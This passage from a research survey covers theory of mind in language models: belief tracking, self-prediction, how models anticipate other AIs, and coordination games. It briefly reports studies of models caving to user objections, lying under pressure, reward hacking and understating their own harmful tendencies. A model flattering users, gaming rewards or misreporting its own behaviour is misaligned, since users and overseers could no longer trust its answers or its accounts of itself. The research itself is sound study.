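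The program then answers the question in stages. It searches the records from latest to earliest for one that settles what Amy thinks, then searches again from the latest for one that settles what Amy thinks Ben thinks, and so on until it finds the record that answers the full question. The program can't stop one person short, as a language model might, and it lists the records it used so that anyone can check them.

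Across the four models, HOPTRACE averaged 70.3% at fourth order and 81.0% at fifth on the prose stories, compared with 39.3% and 34.8% for step-by-step prompting. It made almost no difference at first order, where step-by-step prompting already scored 90.3%. At second order, HOPTRACE scored 67.0%, five percentage points more than step-by-step prompting.

This improvement would have been hard to see on Hi-ToM, an older benchmark. *Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes RecToM, a prompting method that rebuilds the story from the first character's perspective, then the next character's perspective from within that one, and so on. With GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5, RecToM scored 100% on Hi-ToM. When You and colleagues ran it on HOPTOM's prose stories with their own four models, it averaged 54.9%. The models differed, but Hi-ToM contains so few full-order fourth-order questions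 that a perfect score on it doesn't demonstrate fourth-order reasoning.

HOPTRACE's remaining weakness is mostly in the records. On a sample of 90 questions, replacing the model's records with correct ones raised accuracy from 73.1% to 100%. The perfect score is less impressive because HOPTOM's questions were built from the same kind of record. A real conversation would be harder to encode, and HOPTRACE can't yet represent uncertainty or partial trust.

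The program helps some models more than others. When the models had to work out answers from the records without it, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did nearly as well as the program, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash fell to 29.2% and 34.4%. For GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the main difficulty may be extracting who saw what from a story, not reasoning about it afterwards.

### Models that overlook their own ignorance

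An agent that takes part in events also has to consider what it might have missed itself. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, March 2026) tested this with 28 language models and ten people. The model plays a text game with a teammate, B, against one or two opponents. The players watch one another put objects into containers and move them, but don't learn of moves made while they are out of the room. At the end, one player will have to name what is in a container, and a correct answer earns a point. Before that, the model can tell someone the contents or ask someone about them, which loses half a point, or pass, which loses nothing.

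Ackerman reports that, without a reasoning trace, models older than GPT-5 failed every task, while the newest ones matched humans at modelling others. The detailed results are more mixed. In one task, B either is still in the room or has left and missed a change. GPT-5.2-chat and Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly between passing and telling 98.3% of the time, but the much older GPT-4o also scored 90.0%. In a harder task, B has always left the room, and B's belief may or may not still be true. GPT-5.2-chat again scored 98.3%, but the other six models with detailed results scored between 53% and 63%, where 50% is chance. A model that told B the answer whenever B was outside would do well on the first task and score 50% on the second, without tracking what B believed.

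Models that answered without reasoning often wasted half a point by telling B something it already knew. Yet when Ackerman asked six of them what B believed, they identified B's false belief 99.7% of the time. Interactive tests of agents more directly examine the gap between identifying another agent's belief and acting on it.

Models that were good at modelling others did worse when they had to follow more changes in what the characters knew. For example, someone might move an object while B is outside, which makes B's belief false, and then move it back, which makes it true again. Adding irrelevant events had only small and inconsistent effects, which makes it less likely that the models were just confused by long descriptions. Ackerman suggests that they use something like a limited working memory.

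Without a reasoning trace, no model did much better than chance at recognising its own ignorance. In this task, the model sees an apple go into a box, leaves the room while others stay, and learns that it will have to name the contents. It should ask B, who is still inside. Five of the seven models with detailed results scored exactly 50%, the score a player gets by always making the same choice.

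The scoring may explain some of these mistakes, but not all of them. Asking deducts half a point, so a right answer after asking earns only half a point. Passing is therefore better on average for a player who thinks the apple is more than 50% likely to still be there. But when Ackerman asked six models whether they knew *for certain* what the box contained, with no points at stake, they were right only 61.5% of the time, compared with 95.0% for the same question about B.

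When they wrote a reasoning trace before acting, several recent models reached the human level on this task too, and the best were nearly perfect throughout the game. These traces often list what each player has seen. Ackerman gave seven models such a list instead of the story, so they no longer had to track who knew what themselves. With this list, which included a reminder that things can happen while a player is out of the room, their average on the self-knowledge task rose from 53.2% to 91.9%.

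### How a network stores a character's belief

Answers alone can't show whether a model tracks beliefs or relies on familiar plots. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, examined the internal activity of three open models, mainly Llama-3-70B. In a typical story, Bob fills one container with beer, and then Carla fills another with coffee. The experimenters ask what one of them believes a container holds. Their results suggest that the network finds the answer in stages:

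1. As it reads, it labels each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind.
2. At the word for each drink, it stores the labels of the matching character and container.
3. When the question names a character and a container, it looks back for the drink with the same labels and retrieves that drink's own label, such as "second drink".
4. It looks back again with this label and retrieves the word, "coffee".

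Prakash and colleagues call each of these retrievals a lookback. The best evidence for two separate steps comes from copying activity between stories. They took one story whose answer was coffee, the second drink, and another whose answer was tea, the first drink. They then copied the activity at the last word of the second prompt into the first. Copying it from one of the network's late layers changed the answer to tea, but copying it from the middle layers changed the answer to *beer*, which was the first drink in the first story and the wrong answer for both. At that stage the network evidently held the label "first drink" and had not yet looked up the word.

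If the story mentions that Bob can see Carla's actions, the network makes another lookback to retrieve information about what Carla did. The evidence for exactly what this lookback retrieves is weaker. The main experiments covered only two characters and first-order questions that the model answered correctly, so they show that a network can have a systematic method, but not how far that method extends.

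In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot in language models*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied how language models keep beliefs apart from facts. They gave models a story in which Anna believes a red cup is blue. One part of the internal activity, the "value slot", carries the colour whether it is a belief or a fact. Another part, the "router", determines whether the answer comes from Anna's belief or from reality. When Steele and colleagues copied in a router from a story about a different object in another colour, the answer switched between blue and red and never became the other story's colour. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the belief router cut correct answers about beliefs from 95.6% to zero. *Mechanist* (2026), which describes an AI system that searches for such mechanisms, reports "belief heads" in models from the Pythia and OLMo families.

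Evidence about nested beliefs is thin. Steele et al. found signs that second-order beliefs use the same value slot with a separate router, but each of these findings comes from a single model. You et al. found that in third-order questions, information about each character moves directly from that character's name to the point where the model answers, without passing through the other names. If the network looks up an event by a set of names, instead of building Amy's view and then Ben's view inside it, losing the final name would produce the shallow errors that Gemma and Qwen3 make. This explanation is speculative, and You et al. caution that their tests don't rule out nested representations.

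## Do language models understand other language models?

Most theory-of-mind stories are about people, but an agent's partner may well be another language model, or even a copy of itself. A copy should be the easiest partner to understand, because any accurate information a model had about its own abilities and habits would also apply to the copy.

### Instructions for an identical copy

Mukherjee and Chang (2024), in *Silico-centric Theory of Mind*, tested this with GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model now long out of date. They told it that another language model was about to take Strange Stories, a psychological test with 16 short stories and a question about each. They asked whether the other model would benefit from instructions on how to approach the test, and told GPT-4-Turbo to write the instructions if they might help and otherwise to output nothing. One version of the prompt added that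 the other model was identical to GPT-4-Turbo.

GPT-4-Turbo wrote instructions in all 250 trials of both versions. The instructions averaged 2,918 characters in the ordinary version and 3,049 when the prompt mentioned a copy. Yet copies that took the test without help averaged 1.962 points out of 2 per question, and those with instructions averaged 1.966 and 1.963 in the two versions. Another copy, acting as referee, judged the instructions useful every time. Mukherjee and Chang conclude that GPT-4-Turbo treated its copies as less capable than itself and showed no theory of mind towards other AI systems.

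The instructions may reflect habit, since developers train chatbots to be helpful and they rarely leave a request unanswered. The prompt also suggested what the instructions might contain, such as advice to analyse characters' actions and to remember that their beliefs can differ from reality, and the typical instructions followed these suggestions closely. A better test would vary the difficulty of the copy's task. If GPT-4-Turbo wrote just as much for a copy that had to add two and two, the length would not be evidence of its view of the copy. The extra 4.5% for a known copy is also weak evidence, because the two prompts differed slightly in other wording.

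Mukherjee and Chang also assume that a copy can't benefit from instructions, because it already has the same knowledge. But instructions can change how a model uses what it knows, even if they contain no new facts. In the inspection game described earlier, GPT-4.1 earned about 50% more when prompted to predict the employer's choice first. The instructions for Strange Stories were unnecessary only because GPT-4-Turbo already scored nearly perfectly, and it would have had to know that about itself, so the experiment is at least partly a test of self-knowledge.

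### Can a model predict its own behaviour?

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested self-knowledge on a much larger scale. It measured how language models behaved in nine evaluations, including tests of demographic bias, lying under pressure and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), and then asked the models to predict the results. The study has 12 entries. Six are small or mid-sized models, and the other six are Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without a reasoning step.

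One of the evaluations measures sycophancy. A model answers exam questions correctly, a user objects, and the experimenters record how often the model abandons its answer. They do this separately for each exam subject, since a model might give way more often in law than in algebra. The model then predicts its own rate for each subject. When Llama-3.3-70B had only a description of the situation, it predicted 0% for every subject, which was wrong and didn't identify where it was most likely to give way.

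Blandfort and Pawar score predictions by their correlation with the measured rates. A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the rates, and 0 means the two are unrelated. Correlation doesn't measure whether predictions are too high or too low, so a model that predicted 1%, 2% and 3% for true rates of 10%, 20% and 30% would score 1.

A positive correlation alone doesn't show self-knowledge. If every model gives way more often in law, a model can predict its own results correctly just by knowing how AI assistants usually behave. Blandfort and Pawar therefore asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". They also checked how well *other* models' answers about themselves predicted the first model's behaviour. The average correlations were:

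| What the models saw | Answers about itself | Answers about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

A correlation of 0.24 is modest, meaning the predictions account for about 6% of the variation in behaviour (0.24² ≈ 0.06). The general question did about as well, at +0.28, a difference within the margin of error. Much of that difference comes from PropensityBench, an evaluation of misuse under pressure, where questions about a named model mostly produced flat denials. On the other eight evaluations, both questions average about +0.26.

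The +0.35 comes from averaging several models' answers, which tends to cancel out their individual errors, so it doesn't prove that other models predict a model's behaviour better than the model itself does. A fairer comparison takes each model's answers separately. These had a correlation of +0.27 with the answering model's own behaviour and +0.25 with that of other models.

Blandfort and Pawar describe this as a theory of AI behaviour, not a self-model. A model can often tell which questions would make an AI assistant give way, but not whether it gives way on different questions from other assistants. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learned this general theory from text about AI assistants, and that nothing in their training rewarded them for tracking their own tendencies.

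The models might also have scored alike because they behave alike, which would leave nothing individual to know. To check, Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of each model's behaviour was its own:

model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between a model's measured rates and the average rates of the other models, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If r were 0.6 and c were 0.9, the share would be about 56%. The estimates ranged from about 4% for ability in different exam subjects, where the same subjects are hard for every model, to about 97% for evaluations of whether agents break a policy during a longer task.

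Self-knowledge would help most on the two policy evaluations. There, the question about the model itself did better than the general question, with correlations of +0.11 and +0.22 compared with −0.09 and +0.02. But other models' answers about themselves had correlations of +0.24 and +0.21, so the advantage wasn't specific to the model being predicted. These two evaluations are the hardest to forecast because the models saw only how each task began.

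Naming the model affects how high its predictions are. In the evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour, models predicted lower rates for themselves than for AI agents in general, by 15 percentage points when they saw only a description and by 9 points when they saw the exact questions. In the ability test, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves. An agent that wants to know whether its partner would misuse a tool should probably ask what AI agents in general would do, because the partner's answer about itself is no more informative and errs in the partner's favour.

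The three frontier models were no better at describing themselves. When two of them had the exact questions, reasoning improved their predictions about themselves, but it improved their predictions about AI agents in general just as much. The comparison covers only four evaluations, and its margin of error is too wide to rule out a small gain in self-knowledge. It also can't fully distinguish a model that can't predict its own behavior from one that can but gives a false answer.

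Records of models' behaviour were more useful for prediction than asking the models questions. When models saw their own measured results under other conditions, their predictions reached a correlation of +0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, reached +0.28 when it predicted the same models from the same records. The best predictor was the average measured behaviour of the other models, which had a correlation of +0.53 with a model's own. An agent that meets an unfamiliar partner will probably learn more from data on how similar systems have behaved than from the partner's description of itself, except where systems differ as much as they did in the policy evaluations.

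### The dispute over self-prediction

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked narrower questions and reached a more positive conclusion. For example, they asked a model what the second character of its response would be if it had to continue a sentence beginning "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would have continued with "Fuji", the correct answer was "u". The model had to answer immediately, without writing out the continuation.

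At first, the models did about as well as if they had always given the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned them, which means that they trained them further on a specific task, using 30,000 examples of their own behaviour. They also trained each model on the same number of examples of another model's behaviour. On new tasks, the models predicted themselves best:

| Model whose behaviour is being predicted | Prediction by itself | Prediction by the other model |
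|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% correct | 31.8% correct (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% correct | 36.6% correct (Llama 3.1 70B) |

The advantage can't come from one model being more capable, since it appears in both directions. More training data wouldn't have removed it either, because GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples. Binder and colleagues conclude that a model has *privileged access* to itself, meaning it has information that another model can't get from examples. They suggest this works by self-simulation, in which the network internally computes what it would have written and then extracts the second character.

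Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) object in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that Llama and GPT-4o are very different systems, so differences in their training might make each hard for the other to predict, even if neither has any special insight into itself. A model is always more similar to itself than to any other model, so an advantage in self-prediction might only reflect that similarity.

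To separate the two explanations, Song and colleagues compared 21 openly available models, some of which were nearly identical. Several versions of OLMo, for instance, differed only in the random numbers at the start of their training. The models saw pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. For each pair, Song and colleagues measured a model's preference in two ways:

- They calculated which sentence the network considered more probable, and by how much. This is a direct measure of what the model has learned.
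- They asked the model in words which sentence was better English.

If a model has privileged access, its stated answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model. Song and colleagues found no such advantage. How well one model's answers matched another's probabilities depended on how similar the two models were, with no extra benefit when they were the same model. They also report no evidence of privileged access in a second experiment, on which of two words better continues a text.

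These results don't directly contradict the earlier ones, because Song and colleagues used models without any training in self-prediction, and Binder and colleagues also found little ability before training. The objection about similarity still applies to the comparison between Llama and GPT-4o. Binder and colleagues partly answer it with another experiment, in which they changed the behaviour of their self-predicting GPT-4o by training it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They didn't train it to predict its new behaviour, but on questions where its behaviour had changed, it predicted the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. Its predictions had evidently changed along with its behaviour. But the similarity explanation also fits this result, since the altered model is more similar to itself than to its earlier version.

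The two explanations have much the same consequence for an agent trying to understand its partner. If a model predicts itself by simulating itself, a copy with the same weights and prompt can run the same simulation, so any privileged access extends to copies. The advantage should shrink as the partner becomes less similar. Self Other-Modeling, which uses an agent's own network to interpret its partner, has the same weakness.

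So far, models' advantage in predicting their own behavior is limited to a narrow range of tasks. It disappeared when the models had to predict whether they would change an answer after a user objected. Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time. The models also couldn't predict features of longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. Training in self-prediction didn't clearly help them coordinate with copies of themselves either.

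Blandfort and Pawar offer an explanation that would reconcile these results with theirs. The second character of a one-word response depends on something the network computes while processing the prompt, so training can teach the network to report it. But the rate at which a model gives way to users is spread over many separate conversations, so no single run of the network contains it. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour, the models learned to predict some of the rates they had trained on. The training also changed how the models behaved, so their predictions partly described their earlier behaviour.

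Even successful self-simulation wouldn't show that a model has thoughts about its own thoughts. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that strong claims of introspection need evidence that one process in the model represents another, and that current experiments don't provide it. Planting a concept in a model's activations tests introspection more directly than asking the model to predict its behaviour. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), even the best models detected and named the planted concept only about 20% of the time, and the paper calls the ability "highly unreliable".

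### What models expect of AI opponents

Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, used the game from the discussion of level-k reasoning, in which the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average guess. Each of 28 models played 50 times under each of three conditions, for a total of 4,200 trials. The prompt said that the opponents were humans, "other AI models" or "AI models like you". Here are the median guesses of five of the models:

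| Model | Against humans | Against other AI models | Against "AI models like you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19 | 8.25 | 3.25 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 15 | 11 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 15 | 3 | 15 |

A low guess means a model expects its opponents to guess low, as they would if they reasoned through many levels. Twelve of the 28 models behaved like GPT-5 and usually chose 0, the Nash equilibrium, against any AI. Nine behaved more like Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4o. Kim calls these 21 models self-aware and says they rank themselves as more rational than other AIs, and other AIs as more rational than humans.

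Kim measured whether a model changes its guess when the prompt describes its opponents differently. A model that simply believed AIs in general are good at such games would guess lower against them, and it would count as self-aware without having any view of itself. Kim's definition of self-awareness doesn't require a significant difference between guesses against "other AI models" and guesses against "AI models like you". Kim also selected the 21 models because they guessed lower against AIs than against humans, so the finding that all 21 did so adds no evidence.

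The phrase "like you" had a much smaller effect than switching from human to AI opponents. Among the 21 models, the median guess was 20 against humans and 0 in both AI conditions. Adding "like you" lowered the average of the models' medians by only 1.15 points, though guesses can't fall below 0, so any further drop in the 12 lowest-guessing models would be hard to see. The effect is probably real, since mean guesses were lower in 20 of the 21 models, but it doesn't have to come from self-knowledge. "Other AI models" might include weak ones, while "like you" implies that the opponents are at least as advanced as the model reading the prompt.

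Taken literally, the phrase gives players no reason to choose 0. If every player is an identical copy and they all choose the same number, they tie, whatever the number is. A guess of 0 makes sense only if a player thinks the others might choose differently.

Kim's study can't show whether the models' expectations were right, because no model played against an opponent, but its results allow a rough check. If all 28 models had played one another with the guesses they made against "other AI models", the average would have been about 9 and the best guess about 6. The 12 models that usually chose 0 therefore expected the other AIs to guess lower than they would have. They were more accurate about people, whose first guesses in the original experiment averaged about 37, which would make 25 the best guess. GPT-4-Turbo's instructions may suggest that a model underestimates its copies, but many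 models here overestimated AI opponents. Neither experiment required a model to know anything specific about the system it was reasoning about.

### What behaviour leaves undetermined

Better data on a partner would help, but even perfect observation has limits. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive these limits mathematically in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They assume that an agent has a world model, an internal account of what causes what, and always chooses the best action according to that model. An observer knows the agent's goal, has seen the results of every available action in the agent's usual environment, and knows that the agent predicts those results correctly. The observer must then predict what the agent will do when something in the environment changes.

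Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. A patient's blood pressure is either at level 0 or at level 1, and it affects the outcome. In the AI's usual environment, 40% of patients do well with treatment A and 60% with treatment B, so the AI prefers B. Now the AI has to treat patients who take a second drug that sets everyone's blood pressure to level 1. Two different world models fit everything that the observer has seen:

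| Share of patients who do well | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Usual environment, according to both world models | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, according to world model 1 | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, according to world model 2 | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first world model will keep choosing B, and one with the second will switch to A. The two AIs have behaved identically up to this point, and each one's world model is correct for the environment it knows.

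The two world models can disagree because only 40% of patients had level 1 to begin with. Both models have to match the evidence for those patients, which is that half do well with treatment A (20% of all patients) and all do well with treatment B (40% of all patients). This puts B ahead by 20 percentage points. The other 60% had level 0, so no one has seen how either treatment works for them at level 1. Their results could shift the comparison by up to 60 points in either direction, so the AI may believe anything from B being 40 points worse to B being 80 points better.

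In a case like this, the observer can be sure that the AI won't choose A only if

(share seen to do well with B at level 1) − (share seen to do well with A at level 1) > share never seen at level 1

The left side is 20% here and the right side is 60%, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. If 90% of patients had started at level 1, a lead of just over 10 points would have been enough to rule one out. Bellot and colleagues prove that their general version of this condition is exact. Whenever it fails for a treatment, some world model fits all the observations and makes that treatment the best choice.

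Observing the agent in several environments can narrow the range. The range widens if the observer assumes only that the agent's beliefs about its usual environment are approximately right, or only that its goal resembles the one the observer has in mind. If the agent learns that something has changed but not how, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any decision.

The result concerns observers who know only what an agent has done. No amount of observation would let them predict the switch to treatment A, but another agent with the same world model could predict it by working out what it would choose itself. However, an agent can't tell from behaviour alone that its partner shares its world model, because a partner with a different one may have acted identically until now.

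## Do agents act correctly on what they infer about each other?

An agent's prediction about its partner is useful only if the agent acts on it. People usually act on their predictions without a reminder, so psychologists can learn a lot from asking for the prediction alone. Language models are less consistent, and several research groups now test both what models can predict and what they do.

### Predicting rock without playing paper

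In *Position* (2025, first released in December 2024), Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues found that several openly available models played poorly against a rock-paper-scissors opponent who chose rock in all 100 rounds. The models correctly predicted rock but still chose rock, paper and scissors about equally often, instead of playing paper to win. Riemer and colleagues introduced the terms "literal theory of mind" for predicting another agent's behavior and "functional theory of mind" for responding well to it. They argue that most benchmarks are "broken" because they test only the literal kind.

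Their measure of functional theory of mind is regret, the number of points a player misses per round:

regret = (points for the best response) − (points the player earned)

A win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The table gives results against opponents that always repeat one move. Against constant rock, for example, paper earns 1 point per round and random play averages 0, so a random player's regret is 1. The last column gives the regret each player would have had if it had always played the move that beats the one it predicted.

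| Player | Correct predictions | Actual regret | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.7% | 0.074 | 0.544 |

Llama 2's predictions were wrong 3.2% of the time. Acting on a wrong prediction leads to a tie or a loss, which is on average 1.5 points worse than a win. If Llama 2 had always acted on its predictions, its regret would have been 0.032 × 1.5 = 0.048, but it played hardly better than chance.

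One could defend playing all three moves equally often, since it is the game's Nash equilibrium and no opponent can exploit it. Riemer and colleagues answer that an equilibrium protects a player against the worst possible opponent, and many real partners are very different from that.

A more serious problem is that they asked for predictions and moves in separate prompts, so a model may not have made any prediction when it chose its move. They therefore also tried including the model's prediction in the prompt for its move. Mixtral's regret was then 0.643, although its predictions were 92% correct and acting on them would have reduced its regret to 0.119. When they told Llama 3 70B what its opponent was about to play, its regret was 0.238, still higher than that of the simple program, which had to learn from experience.

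Part of the trouble seems to be arithmetic rather than theory of mind. When Llama 3 knew the opponent's next move and had the payoff table but not the game's history, its regret rose to 1.275, worse than random play. When it had the history but not the payoffs, its regret was only 0.103. It apparently relied on which moves had won before and couldn't reliably look up the winning move in the table.

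The DeepSeek model, which was trained in step-by-step reasoning, showed the reverse pattern, playing better than its predictions would have allowed. A player can learn that paper keeps winning without believing that its opponent will play rock, so good play doesn't prove that a player has a good model of its opponent. Learning which move wins has limits when the opponent reacts. Against tit-for-tat partners, the same model's regret in rock-paper-scissors was 0.906, compared with 0.224 for the simple program, though it beat the program in a cooperative game.

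All these models are old, and the strongest result doesn't hold for every newer one. GPT-5, as described earlier, outscored people at rock-paper-scissors against opponents of three reasoning depths.

### From observation to belief to action

A poor move can come from a wrong belief about the opponent or from a failure to act on a right one. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, a paper from May 2026, tried to separate the two by examining the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played three kinds of game:

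- a repeated game in which two players each choose action A or B, against an opponent that chooses A with a fixed but hidden probability
- a simple form of poker with three players, 20 cards and up to three rounds of betting
- The Chameleon, in which everyone except one player knows a secret word, and the others try to identify that player from one-word clues

Just before a model chose an action, Sobotka and colleagues recorded its activity and used a linear probe to estimate the game's hidden facts. The probe is a weighted sum of the recorded numbers, with weights fitted on other games in which the researchers knew those facts. They call the probe's estimate the model's internal belief. They also asked the model directly about the same facts.

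The agents' internal beliefs were more accurate than their stated ones in four of five comparisons, including those about the opponent's strategy and an opponent's card. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, where beliefs had to be measured with a cruder kind of probe.

A probe might infer the answer itself, so Sobotka and colleagues trained an equally simple predictor on the raw information in the prompt. The predictor did little better than chance at identifying an opponent's type or the game's Nash equilibrium, which means that the network had done substantial inference on those. But it came close to the probe on the opponent's strategy, which is little more than a count of past moves.

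The models also got worse at updating their beliefs as a game went on. Suppose one type of opponent plays A 80% of the time and another plays it 40%. Each time a player sees A, the odds in favour of the first type should double. The models' internal beliefs changed by about the right amount in early rounds, but by too little later. Their agreement with Bayes' rule fell to less than half its initial value by round 10. In Llama 3.1, the opponent's first and latest moves were the easiest to recover from the network, and those in the middle were the hardest. An opponent might exploit this by cooperating at the start and end and cheating in between, though Sobotka and colleagues didn't test that.

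The second problem is that the models did not make full use of their beliefs when choosing how to act. In about 95% of the repeated games, a model would have earned more by playing the best response to its own internal belief. For Llama 3.1, doing so would have achieved 96.2% of the improvement possible with perfect knowledge of the opponent's strategy. The models could also have played better by acting on the beliefs they stated in words.

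Some of this gap is unrelated to beliefs about the opponent. In a sample prompt from the paper, action B earns the model 9.6 or 7.9 points, depending on the opponent's move, and action A earns 4.2 or 4.4. B is better either way, yet the player chose A at least twice in the prompt's history. If all the payoffs are independent random numbers, one action will be better whatever the opponent does in half of all games. A mistake in those games is a failure to compare payoffs. Llama 3 had similar trouble with the payoff table in rock-paper-scissors.

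The models also favoured the letter A. A model often gave A a probability above 0.9 when A was the best response to the internal belief, but when B was the best response, B's probability was much lower and varied widely. The models still favoured A when the researchers swapped the labels.

Sobotka and colleagues tested whether the beliefs influenced actions by altering the network's activity in the direction the probe had identified. In the repeated game, this moved the model's choices towards the intended ones in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. In poker, altering gpt-oss's activity did no better than chance. Either the models make little use of these beliefs, or the probe captures only part of what they use. Writing the belief into the prompt changed the models' actions more strongly, but didn't consistently raise their payoffs.

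The prompts for actions called for only the letter of a move, so the models had no room to reason in writing. Newer models do better, but the problem hasn't disappeared. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between belief and action largely closed in games with two actions but reappeared in games with three.

### Choosing the same word

Both of those studies used opponents that were mostly simple or had opposing interests. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, July 2026), a Google study, tested cooperation. In its Epistemic Asymmetry Schelling Task, two copies of a model see the same four words in different orders and have to pick the same word without communicating. The task is named after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people coordinate on options that stand out to everyone. Two of the study's researchers, Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street, had also worked on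 the story test on which GPT-4 matched adults. They and their colleagues now caution that a model may pass tests of that sort by recognising familiar material.

Each player receives a profession. In one scenario, the first player is a tailor, the second is a surgeon, and the words are *fabric*, *scalpel*, *stitches* and *bicycle*. The right choice depends on what each player knows.

In the symmetric condition, each player knows the other's profession, and both know this. *Fabric* suits the tailor and *scalpel* suits the surgeon, but the players have no reason to prioritize one over the other. *Stitches* fits both professions, so both players should choose it. A player could also get this right just by looking for the word that fits both professions, without considering what its partner knows.

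In the asymmetric condition, the tailor knows that its partner is a surgeon, but the surgeon knows nothing about the tailor. The surgeon can't tell that *stitches* fits both of them, but it knows that its partner is aware of its profession, so *scalpel* is its natural choice. The tailor can infer this, so it should also choose *scalpel* rather than *fabric* or *stitches*.

In the zero-knowledge condition, neither player knows the other's profession, and both know that neither does. If each chooses the word closest to its own work, the tailor picks *fabric*, the surgeon picks *scalpel*, and they lose. Each needs a word that doesn't depend on its own profession, and Rocca and colleagues expect *bicycle*, a common word unrelated to either job. That answer is less compelling than the other two. *Stitches* goes with both *fabric* and *scalpel*, so two players who ignored their professions might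 choose it as the most connected word in the list. They would win, but the study would count the match as accidental.

Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models on ten scenarios, each under three conditions and with three prompts, for a total of 90 games per model and 1,260 overall. One prompt asked for an immediate answer, another for step-by-step reasoning, and the third told the model to reason about what the other player knew. The models were Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite, four sizes each of Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral NeMo 12B, Qwen 2.5 7B and DeepSeek-R1 14B. All but the two Gemini models are open models with at most 31 billion parameters.

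| Condition | Expected word in the example | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Most other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | *stitches* | Near 100% | Under 50% |
| Asymmetric | *scalpel* | Near 100% | About 20–30% |
| Zero knowledge | *bicycle* | Struggled unless told to consider the other player's knowledge | About 10–30% with that instruction, near 0% without it |

Two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word about 6% of the time (1 in 16), so 20–30% is better than chance. But each model played only ten games per condition with each prompt, so a score of 30% means three successes, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 10% to 60%. The overall pattern is more reliable than any one model's score.

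In the asymmetric condition, most failures came from the better-informed player, and the main error was treating private knowledge as if the partner shared it. In one case, the tailor chose *fabric* after reasoning that the surgeon knew its profession, though the prompt had said the surgeon did not. In the zero-knowledge condition, players most often failed by assuming that the word closest to their own profession would stand out to anyone. A carpenter with an unknown partner chose *sawdust* because the partner might "use the same logic", but a pianist using that logic would choose a musical term.

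Rocca and colleagues also report many games in which a model correctly described what both players knew but the pair still failed. They take this as a sign that models struggle to turn inferences into actions, but the pair also loses if only the other player makes a mistake. If the tailor chooses *fabric* and the surgeon correctly chooses *scalpel*, the surgeon's reasoning is counted among the failures even though it was sound.

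A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also classified the errors by judging the written reasoning, and Rocca and colleagues haven't yet measured how well its judgements agree with people's. Gemini generated the scenarios too, and it achieved the best scores. A model may find it easier to pick the "shared" word if it decided which words go with which professions. This can't fully explain Gemini's scores, since choosing *scalpel* over *stitches* requires attention to who knows what. Tests on people and on pairs of different models would help to show how much of Gemini's lead comes from theory of mind.

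### A hint for one listener but not another

An agent sometimes has to make itself understood to a partner but not to a rival. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) tests this with a board game. Alice and Bob share four numbered keywords, such as *star*, *jazz*, *thunder* and *plane*, which Eve can't see. Each turn, Alice receives a code of three different digits from 1 to 4 and gives a public hint for the keyword that matches each digit. For 2-3-4, she might say "bass, Zeus, takeoff". Bob and Eve then guess the code separately, and everyone learns the answer. Alice and Bob win if they get through eight turns without Bob guessing wrong twice or Eve guessing right twice.

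Eve gets better as past hints accumulate. Suppose Alice has already used "lightning" and "Zeus" for digit 3, and now says "electric". Bob can connect this with *thunder* or, because of electric guitars, with *jazz*. But Eve would connect it with the earlier hints for digit 3, and Alice knows this. If Alice had meant *thunder*, she would probably have chosen a less obvious hint, so Bob should lean towards *jazz*. To infer this, he needs a second-order belief about what Alice thinks Eve will think.

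Lupu and colleagues recorded ten games in which human pairs played against Llama 3.1 70B as Eve. They then replaced the human Bob with various models while keeping the human hints and Eve's guesses the same:

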